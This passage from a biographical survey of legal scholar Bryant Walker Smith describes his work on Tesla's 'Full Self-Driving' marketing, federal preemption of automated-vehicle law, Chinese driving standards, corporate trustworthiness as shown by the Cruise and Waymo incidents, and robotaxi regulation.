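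The department accepted her findings on December 16 but reduced the penalty. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing license and gave the company 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Tesla replied that no customer had come forward to complain. It still had a lot to lose, because cars registered in California equaled about 11 percent of its worldwide deliveries in the first nine months of 2025.

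Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On February 17, 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that it would not suspend either license.

### What "self-driving" means

A week after the hearing ended, Smith finished an article on its central term, "self-driving." In *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, Smith (2025) argues that the term correctly describes only a system whose user does not need to pay attention. As evidence, he documents a broad consensus on this meaning among the companies that develop vehicle technology, including Tesla, and the agencies that regulate it.

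If the whole industry has been using "self-driving" in a stricter sense, it is hard to defend the name "Full Self-Driving" by arguing that the term is loose and that a car which steers itself through a city is self-driving in some ordinary sense. Waymo, Google's former self-driving car project, announced in *Why you'll hear us say autonomous driving* (2021) that it would switch to "autonomous" because some automakers were wrongly applying "self-driving" to driver assistance. Waymo plainly shared Smith's understanding of the word, but its decision to stop using it suggests that the consensus was under strain by 2021.

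Tesla's own wording is the most damaging to the company. The website text in the DMV's accusation described a car that makes the whole trip while the person in the driver's seat does nothing, which is exactly what Smith means by self-driving. But Tesla called the same system Level 2 when it wrote to its regulator about the product it was shipping.

The article is limited as evidence in an advertising case. Advertising law protects car buyers, and what developers and regulators mean by a word is only indirect evidence of what buyers take it to mean. Readers can check Smith's citations, but he was also involved in the litigation. His abstract describes his conclusion as "foundational to multiple ongoing legal proceedings", and he had just testified in one of them.

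Tesla might also argue that Smith's two positions conflict, because if the car cannot drive itself, the testing rules do not apply to it, and if it can, the advertising was true. The distinction between functional and aspirational levels answers this objection. Testing rules exist because of what a company is trying to build and has not yet made safe, whereas a buyer needs to know what the car does today.

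California's DMV accepted the new name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which falls short of what Smith's argument calls for. By his definition, the name contradicts itself, because a system that needs supervision is not self-driving. The DMV itself had said in 2022 that a contradictory disclaimer does not cure a misleading claim. Perhaps it accepted the new name because the warning is now part of it, where a buyer can hardly miss it.

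### Advice to the Department of Transportation

While the California case moved slowly toward its hearing, Smith was vice-chair of the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts and interested parties that advised the US Department of Transportation. The committee delivered its recommendations in December 2024. Smith (2026), *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, summarizes its general approach to artificial intelligence: because both the technology and its regulation are uncertain, the government should set clear goals and work toward them in steps, revising as it learns. The committee also recognized that many AI problems may lie beyond the department's authority or capability. With privacy, for example, it is unclear which federal agency is responsible for what.

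The committee was more specific about automated driving. It made recommendations about data and called for a workplan on how automated vehicles should deal with firefighters, police and ambulance crews. It also proposed early-warning systems for workers whose jobs may change or disappear, which would involve state governments and other agencies and provide nearly current employment information. Smith endorsed all of these in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026), his written replies to three senators.

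One of the committee's warnings came true within about a year. It had cautioned that automated vehicles might fail at intersections with dead traffic signals, and might stop in dangerous places when a power cut or heavy phone traffic slowed their contact with human advisers. As an advisory body, it could not make companies prepare for these risks. In December 2025 a power outage in San Francisco knocked out signals, and Waymo's robotaxis sent so many requests for help that its remote staff could not keep up, and the cars contributed to gridlock. Waymo said publicly that it had planned for individual signal failures but not for somewhat wider ones. Smith gave the company credit for the explanation and pointed out that a regional blackout or a large earthquake would be far worse.

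### The case for one federal framework

On February 4, 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on what Congress should do about automated vehicles. The witnesses from Tesla, Waymo and an industry association argued for a single federal framework. Smith opposed the preemption part of that idea, which would let federal law override state or local law.

A good argument for preemption starts from how American law divides the subject. Federal standards govern how a vehicle performs, and a state may not set a different standard for the same aspect of performance. States license drivers and write the rules of the road. This division works tolerably well while drivers are human. Once software does the driving, a state rule about how the driver must behave is in effect a rule about how to design the product, and each state could write a different one. A company would then have to alter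 its system at state lines or build for the strictest state.

Smith agrees that automated driving blurs the line between driver and vehicle, but he doubts that preemption would give companies the certainty they want. The history of the existing law supports him. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 addresses preemption in a few sentences, yet companies and victims waited decades to learn what they meant. The act bars states from setting different vehicle standards, but it also says that meeting the federal standard does not excuse a manufacturer from liability for injuries. The Supreme Court nonetheless held in 2000, in *Geier v. American Honda*, that a crash victim could not win a lawsuit over a missing airbag, because the federal standard let automakers choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts. In 2011, in *Williamson v. Mazda*, the Court allowed a suit over a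 lap-only belt, although the standard had let automakers choose between that and a lap-and-shoulder belt.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390), a House bill, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is reasonably safe. It would also limit what states can do. Smith's answers list twelve questions about its preemption language alone. He asks which companies count as "manufacturers", since a narrow reading might let vehicles reach the road with no manufacturer subject to the bill, while a broad one could strip states of authority over almost everyone involved. He asks whether a state could require an automated driving company to hold something like a driver's license. He also asks how a court should apply both a clause that forbids states to prohibit a manufacturer from offering an automated vehicle for sale and another that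 preserves state laws relating to the sale of such vehicles.

Better drafting could answer some of the twelve but not all, because nobody yet knows what businesses the technology will produce, and Smith doubts that Congress would be eager to fix its mistakes later. The House was still considering the bill when he wrote on February 27. On May 1 Congress was still arguing over who should write the rules, as Miller (2026) described in *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All*. As his title suggests, the companies and their opponents have interests other than safety.

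The hearing also touched on competition with China, which Smith found puzzling. Congress cannot preempt Chinese law, and companies in China have to negotiate with each city where they want to run vehicles without a safety driver, so an industry can evidently grow under local permission. He also told the senators that American companies benefit from a choice of states, since some prefer California for its certainty and others prefer Texas for its flexibility, and Waymo has operated in both. Waymo has a great deal of money, though, so its success does not show that a small developer could operate in both states.

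### What states and cities do

Smith's case for local power is mostly practical. NHTSA can act against defects, but states can order an unsafe vehicle or driver off the road. Cars stay in use for decades and may outlast the standards they met when new, or even the companies that made them, so someone has to keep monitoring them. He would also give NHTSA much more to do. A car with bald tires or an unbelted passenger is not necessarily defective under federal law, but an automated system that will operate such a car might be. The agency lacks the staff for this work. Its entire workforce is about the size of one Amazon warehouse's, and its automated driving team, which recent cuts had reduced further, is smaller than the staff of a single McDonald's.

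Cities already do a lot of unpaid work for the industry. Local officials give companies maps of schools and notice of special events. Firefighters and police wake passengers who have fallen asleep in robotaxis, and they move stuck cars. They want to know how to ticket a company for an ordinary traffic violation, and whether it has a realistic plan for a disaster that cuts off its remote staff. Smith wants emergency crews to be able to move a disabled vehicle with a manual control, because a firefighter in thick gloves may be unable to use a phone, and the noise of an emergency may drown out a voice from the car's speaker. He thinks the House bill could stop NHTSA from requiring such controls in robotaxis, and might stop the states too.

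State law also generally allows injured people to sue, and federal preemption can limit what juries may decide. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Autopilot partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. Tesla had insisted for years that it did not have key data about the crash, until an independent expert recovered the data from the car. Smith points out that the victims could sue only because they were not Tesla customers, whose contracts send disputes to private arbitration.

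His most contentious claim is that communities should keep the power to restrict or even ban automated vehicles. He would not advise any community to use that power. About 100 Americans die on the roads every day, and he told the senators that people should be "concerned about automated driving but terrified about conventional driving". But he thinks rapid change frightens people who have no say in it, and he compares local control to the valve that lets steam out of a boiler. He says the industry can survive a few modern versions of Mackinac Island, the Michigan resort that keeps out cars.

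The strongest argument against Smith's position comes from his own figures. If automated driving turns out to be much safer, places that ban it will have deaths it could have prevented, including those of people too young to vote on the ban. He offers no evidence that a local ban calms opposition, and one city's ban could just as easily encourage the next. He relies instead on a political judgment that people are more willing to listen when they are allowed to say no. As he told the committee, "preserving that option lets me have that conversation."

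## Robotaxis, trustworthy companies and AI: his current scholarship and teaching (2022 to 2026)

Smith is still an associate professor at the University of South Carolina and an affiliate scholar at Stanford. South Carolina lists four courses under his name: torts, products liability, transportation law, and a technology law course called "Law of the Newly Possible".

He taught the last of these as a seminar with a new subject nearly every year. *Seminar on the Law of the Newly Possible*, a page on his website, lists the enforcement of law for 2022, AI-generated text and images for 2023, and climate engineering for 2024. The first two match the subjects of articles he was writing at about the same time. His transportation seminar covered the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, racial discrimination in transportation from 2020 to 2023, and automated driving in 2024, according to *Seminar on Transportation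 Law*. He also plans courses on mathematics in the law and trauma in the law, according to *Courses*.

### Work in China

In 2025 Smith was a visiting professor at Renmin University of China. He has written with three coauthors about cooperation between Chinese and American law schools. In 2026 he and Sven Beiker published a short guide to riding several companies' robotaxis in Chinese cities.

His most detailed work on China is *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an English guide to the laws and technical standards that apply to Levels 3 to 5. He built it with several large language models and worked with experts in China to verify it, but he warns readers to consult the official texts instead of relying on it. The rules change almost weekly. The November 21 version includes a Shanghai taxi ordinance adopted the day before, and in it he cautions readers not to assume that the final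 text matches the public draft.

China is moving from voluntary standards to binding ones. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reported that the first compulsory safety rules for Levels 3 and 4 will take effect on July 1, 2027. Smith's guide explains that a system must be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver. Inspectors will review the manufacturer's safety file and confirm it with tests. In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

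Some of the local rules are more specific than anything Smith has asked of American companies. Under measures Shanghai published in November 2026, a company testing or demonstrating driverless vehicles must send staff within 15 minutes to any vehicle that gets stuck. It must also have one remote safety officer for each vehicle, although the city may let an officer watch up to three.

### Companies as drivers

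Smith's recent work starts from the view that companies drive automated vehicles. Smith told the senators in February 2026 that a company acts through machine agents, the hardware and software that perform the driving, and through human agents, such as the remote staff who advise a vehicle when its software cannot resolve a situation. If a robotaxi blocks a fire station because its software misreads the scene, and a remote assistant then takes two minutes to respond, an engineer needs to know how much each contributed to the delay. In Smith's view, a firefighter or a court can identify the driver without knowing this, because the company is the driver throughout.

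The uniform act of 2019 had already put this idea into legal form. Under the act, an American company would volunteer to be the driver. In slides hosted by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organization, Smith compares the act's "automated driving provider" with similar corporate roles proposed in Britain and Australia. China may go further and give companies no choice. Its legislature published a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law in August 2026. Article 97 would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that occur while the automated system is driving, unless it proves that the violation had nothing to do with the system. Smith's website offers an unofficial *Page-Aligned Guide to Automated-Driving Provisions* for the draft.

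### The trustworthiness test

If companies are the drivers, a regulator might judge the company as well as the car. Smith develops this idea in "The Trustworthy Company", an article for the *Georgetown Law Journal*. He still listed the article as forthcoming in late November 2026, but he has presented its argument publicly since at least 2019.

He starts from the difficulty of proving that a system is safe before many people have ridden in it. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the American rate, an equally dangerous automated system would have a 37 percent chance of driving its first 100 million miles without killing anyone. The chance of a record without deaths would fall to 5 percent at about 300 million miles. No company can drive that far before it launches, and each major software update makes the system's safety uncertain again.

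Smith concludes that the trustworthiness of the companies behind a technology is "our best proxy" for its safety. In his slides *The Trustworthy Automated Driving Company*, Smith (2019) adds that developers have the expertise and information to assess their systems over a whole lifetime, while regulators mostly do not. He writes that safety is "a marriage, not a wedding". An official who approves a car still depends on the company to look after it in the months that follow.

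He sets out the test in three parts on a web page, *The Trustworthy Company*. A trustworthy company makes its safety philosophy public: it describes its work, gives its reasons for considering that work reasonably safe, and tells people why they can accept its word. It promises to market only what it reasonably believes to be safe, to be candid about its limitations and failures, and to make things right when it fails. It keeps that promise by managing public expectations, supervising the product for as long as it is in use, and mitigating harm promptly, fully and publicly.

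In his slides, Smith also judges the technology itself after a system has failed. His 2017 liability article compared an automated system with a human driver and with a similar system. In the slides, he adds that it should have done better than the last system to fail. Each failure then raises the standard for everyone else, which makes sense only if companies can find out what went wrong at their competitors.

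### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, is Smith's main example of a company that broke its promise. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car also hit her. According to Cruise, the car then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

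The company quickly showed a video to regulators and some journalists to establish that the human driver had struck her first, but it did not mention the dragging. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024), Smith called this failure to tell reporters the whole truth the "undeniably egregious part" of the incident. Cruise had decided not to correct its first statement. Its vice president for communications maintained that it did not have to share anything with the press, but Smith answered that it had already shared something. The company later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. It also settled confidentially with the victim.

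Smith also criticized the investigation that Cruise commissioned afterward. The law firm that conducted it also represented General Motors, Cruise's parent company, and its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains almost nothing about General Motors' own. The report has two parts, 109 pages on who knew and said what and a redacted 86-page technical analysis. Koopman (2024), an independent study of the crash, used both. Smith could not see what Cruise gained by redacting even the number of cameras on its cars. He also objected to its talk of rebuilding trust, because people may trust a company that does not deserve it.

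He did not think Cruise was the only wrongdoer. He worried that the usual summary had become "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", which leaves out the driver who hit her and fled.

The case is good evidence that Cruise was untrustworthy, but weaker evidence that trustworthiness predicts safety. The misleading statements came after the injury, so no one could have used them beforehand to judge the car's safety. A defender of the test has to point to an earlier breach or argue that a company willing to hide a failure will probably also be slow to learn from one. That argument is plausible, but the United States has had too few robotaxi companies to check it statistically.

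### Waymo in December 2025

Waymo's stoppages during the San Francisco power outage are a harder case, because the company was fairly open about them. Smith wrote about them in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* before Waymo explained the cause. He considered whether the cars had lost contact with their remote staff, the cars had rejected the advice they received, or Waymo had managed its queue of requests badly. He also noticed some robotaxis blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately.

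Two days later, Waymo explained that requests for human confirmation had backed up, which was closest to the last of his three guesses. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

The stoppages also exposed a weakness in the levels of driving automation. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a safer state, which SAE calls a "minimal risk condition", but the definition sets no minimum level of safety. Smith has spent about four years trying to add one. Without it, a company can claim that a car standing in a busy intersection has done what Level 4 requires. Smith thinks that a system that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, may belong at Level 3. That classification would be awkward for a robotaxi, because Level 3 relies on a driver to take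 over and a robotaxi has none on board.

Smith wanted Waymo to be much more forthcoming about the outage and other recent incidents. Its cars had killed two pets, failed to stop for school buses and failed to notice a stowaway in a trunk. He asked the company to explain what had happened in each case, including what it did not yet know, and to report later when it had made its fixes. In February 2026 he also criticized Waymo for calling the outage "an event of this magnitude" in its explanation, when only one part of one city had lost power.

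By Smith's test, Waymo did far better than Cruise on candor but less well on supervising its product. After the Cruise crash, he had assumed that every company would redesign its cars to detect what was underneath them. The deaths of the two animals suggested that he was wrong, and he warned the senators that the next victims could be children. His test covers both candor and supervision but has no rule for weighing one against the other.

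### Whether companies can game the test

Smith's web page gives no weights or passing score for its nine requirements. Two reasonable officials could therefore disagree about whether Waymo is trustworthy, and a company with skilled publicists could write an impressive safety philosophy without building a safer car. If trustworthiness were required for a permit, companies would have a strong reason to look trustworthy.

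Smith's best answer is to look for "early breaches of trust" instead of trying to measure virtue. His slides list several: making exaggerated claims, misrepresenting evidence, failing to update technologies, exploiting the litigation process and forcing victims into confidential settlements. An official can check for most of these. Smith also asks in the slides why anyone should believe a company that says its system is safe if it has already called that system "full self driving".

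He would also require each company to defend its technology in a public safety case and to state its assumptions so that regulators can challenge them. He told the senators that the supporting data must be available and verifiable, and must include failures as well as successes.

These measures make the test harder to game, but they work best against companies whose misconduct is already known. Cruise might have kept passing for longer if nobody had found out about the dragging. A regulator therefore needs its own access to the data, which would also let it judge some of the safety record directly. Waymo provided over 400,000 trips a week by the time of Smith's 2026 article on robotaxis. If the average trip is five miles, its passengers travel about 100 million miles a year, enough for a regulator to learn a good deal about ordinary crashes. The proxy is more useful for assessing a newcomer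 with few miles, or the risk of a disaster that no company has yet faced.

### Regulating robotaxis

A trustworthy company could still clog the streets or overcharge its passengers. Smith and Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, address those problems in *Regulating Robotaxis*. They argue, with qualifications, that robotaxis should replace personal cars as the main way of getting around.

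One of their reasons is that the average vehicle in the United States is more than 12 years old, and a company that maintains and regularly replaces its fleet would put people in newer ones. Robotaxis could also serve people who cannot drive and replace little-used suburban buses at lower cost.

The authors stress a political advantage of robotaxis that they think others have missed. Economists have long known how to reduce the harm that cars do, for example by charging for pollution and pricing parking at the value of the land. But about 92 percent of American households have a motor vehicle, and many of their members would vote against paying more to use it. Few people own a robotaxi, so a city can impose charges on a handful of fleet companies with much less resistance, provided that it acts before they become popular and powerful. Uber, for example, won many of its fights with cities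 by establishing itself first.

Smith and Wansley would extend the principle of Smith's 2012 article on travel demand to robotaxi companies, charging them for pollution, congestion and wear on the roads. They would charge electric fleets too, because the tires still shed microplastics. They would also limit what companies do with the images their cars collect of people in public.

If a city adds $3 to every robotaxi trip downtown and nothing to the same trip in a private car, some people will drive themselves, which causes the same congestion and adds a parked car. The authors want to minimize such distortions, but the politics that make robotaxis easy to charge also make private cars hard to charge. The gap may close if people give up their cars, though too high a robotaxi charge will slow that down.

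Their other concern is monopoly. Large fleets have lower costs and shorter waits, so one or two companies may end up with most of the market, as Uber and Lyft have in most American cities. Those two cannot raise fares too far, because their customers can still drive or take a bus. If robotaxis put those alternatives out of business, riders will lose that protection.

The article proposes that regulators let any qualified company enter the market, ban contracts that lock customers in, and let riders reach competing networks in one place. In case competition fails anyway, it says fares should be transparent and should not depend on who the rider is. Companies should also keep enough vehicles for an emergency, because a fleet sized for ordinary demand could not evacuate a city whose residents had sold their cars.

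The biggest gain for cities would be land. Fewer parked cars would free curbs for pickup zones, sidewalks and bicycle lanes, and parking lots for homes and parks. Public transit could concentrate on busy routes, where a train or bus carries far more people than cars can. The authors want access for poor and disabled people to improve, but they acknowledge that it could get worse. For example, a disabled passenger who needs help boarding would be worse off if a private service replaced a bus system that had to meet stricter accessibility rules.

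Tal Zarsky reviewed the article in April 2026 for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend work they admire. He called it a must-read but thought it should have covered deliveries by robotaxi, which could worsen some problems while reducing others, such as the danger from delivery bicycles. He also pointed out a privacy benefit. Modern cars record how their owners brake and accelerate, and some manufacturers have reportedly shared these records with data brokers, which raised some drivers' insurance premiums. A robotaxi passenger produces no such record, but the benefit is only partial because the company still has a history of her trips.

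Zarsky's more serious doubt is about timing. Smith and Wansley want governments to act while the industry is still weak, but Waymo belongs to Google's parent company and Zoox to Amazon. Companies of that size may already have too much influence. Zarsky still urged regulators to act without delay.

### AI beyond vehicles

Smith's writing on AI in general is much less substantial than his work on cars. The most unusual piece is "DALL-E Does Palsgraf" (2023), in which he asked an image generator to illustrate a case that nearly every American law student reads. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railroad employees helped a man onto a moving train and knocked loose his package, which contained fireworks. The fireworks exploded and toppled scales onto Helen Palsgraf, who stood farther along the platform. The majority held that the railroad owed her no duty because nobody could have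 foreseen the danger to her.

Smith gave the image generator the majority's and the dissent's versions of the facts, and drew lessons from the pictures about how lawyers should think about AI. The case suits the exercise because the two opinions describe the scene differently, and a picture has to show Mrs. Palsgraf at a particular distance even if a judge leaves it vague. The majority puts the scales "many feet away", while the dissent guesses at 25 or 30 feet and perhaps less.

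"Ideal Enforcement" (2024), which Smith wrote with Jeffrey Michael and Johnathon Ehsani, uses traffic law to examine what happens when automation and private monitoring make it possible to detect nearly every violation. Legislators have set many limits on the assumption that police will catch only a few offenders. If everyone on a road drives 70 in a 65 zone, a state with perfect enforcement would have to fine them all or decide what limit it really wants. The article proposes principles for better enforcement.

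Smith and Wansley count consistent automated enforcement of safety rules among the known remedies for road deaths, but Smith is concerned about who holds the information. He told the senators that governments can get information from companies that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. Automated driving companies say they do not automatically comply with requests for such information, but he wants people to be protected by law rather than by a corporate policy that the next chief executive could change.

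In 2022 he also drafted a short statement on how universities might approach AI, which he published in 2023. In a 2025 speech, "For Humanity", he argued that technology makes humanity more important.

The AI risks that Smith discusses mostly concern power and safety in daily life. They include unsafe products, companies that lie about them, surveillance, lost jobs, and criminals who use cars and computers as weapons. He has also written about automated weapons. In a 2016 article, "Controlling Humans and Machines", he considered systems that would stop a human from using lethal force, and warned that a bias toward human authority could leave humans with too much of it.

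He does not appear to have taken a public position on catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI could kill a large part of humanity or escape human control. He does not mention it in the summaries of his own publications. His website lists a page titled "Hierarchy of AI Fears" among its key resources, but the title does not show how likely he thinks such a catastrophe is. In his answers to the senators, he treated AI as another "enormous social experiment", comparable to the arrival of the car.
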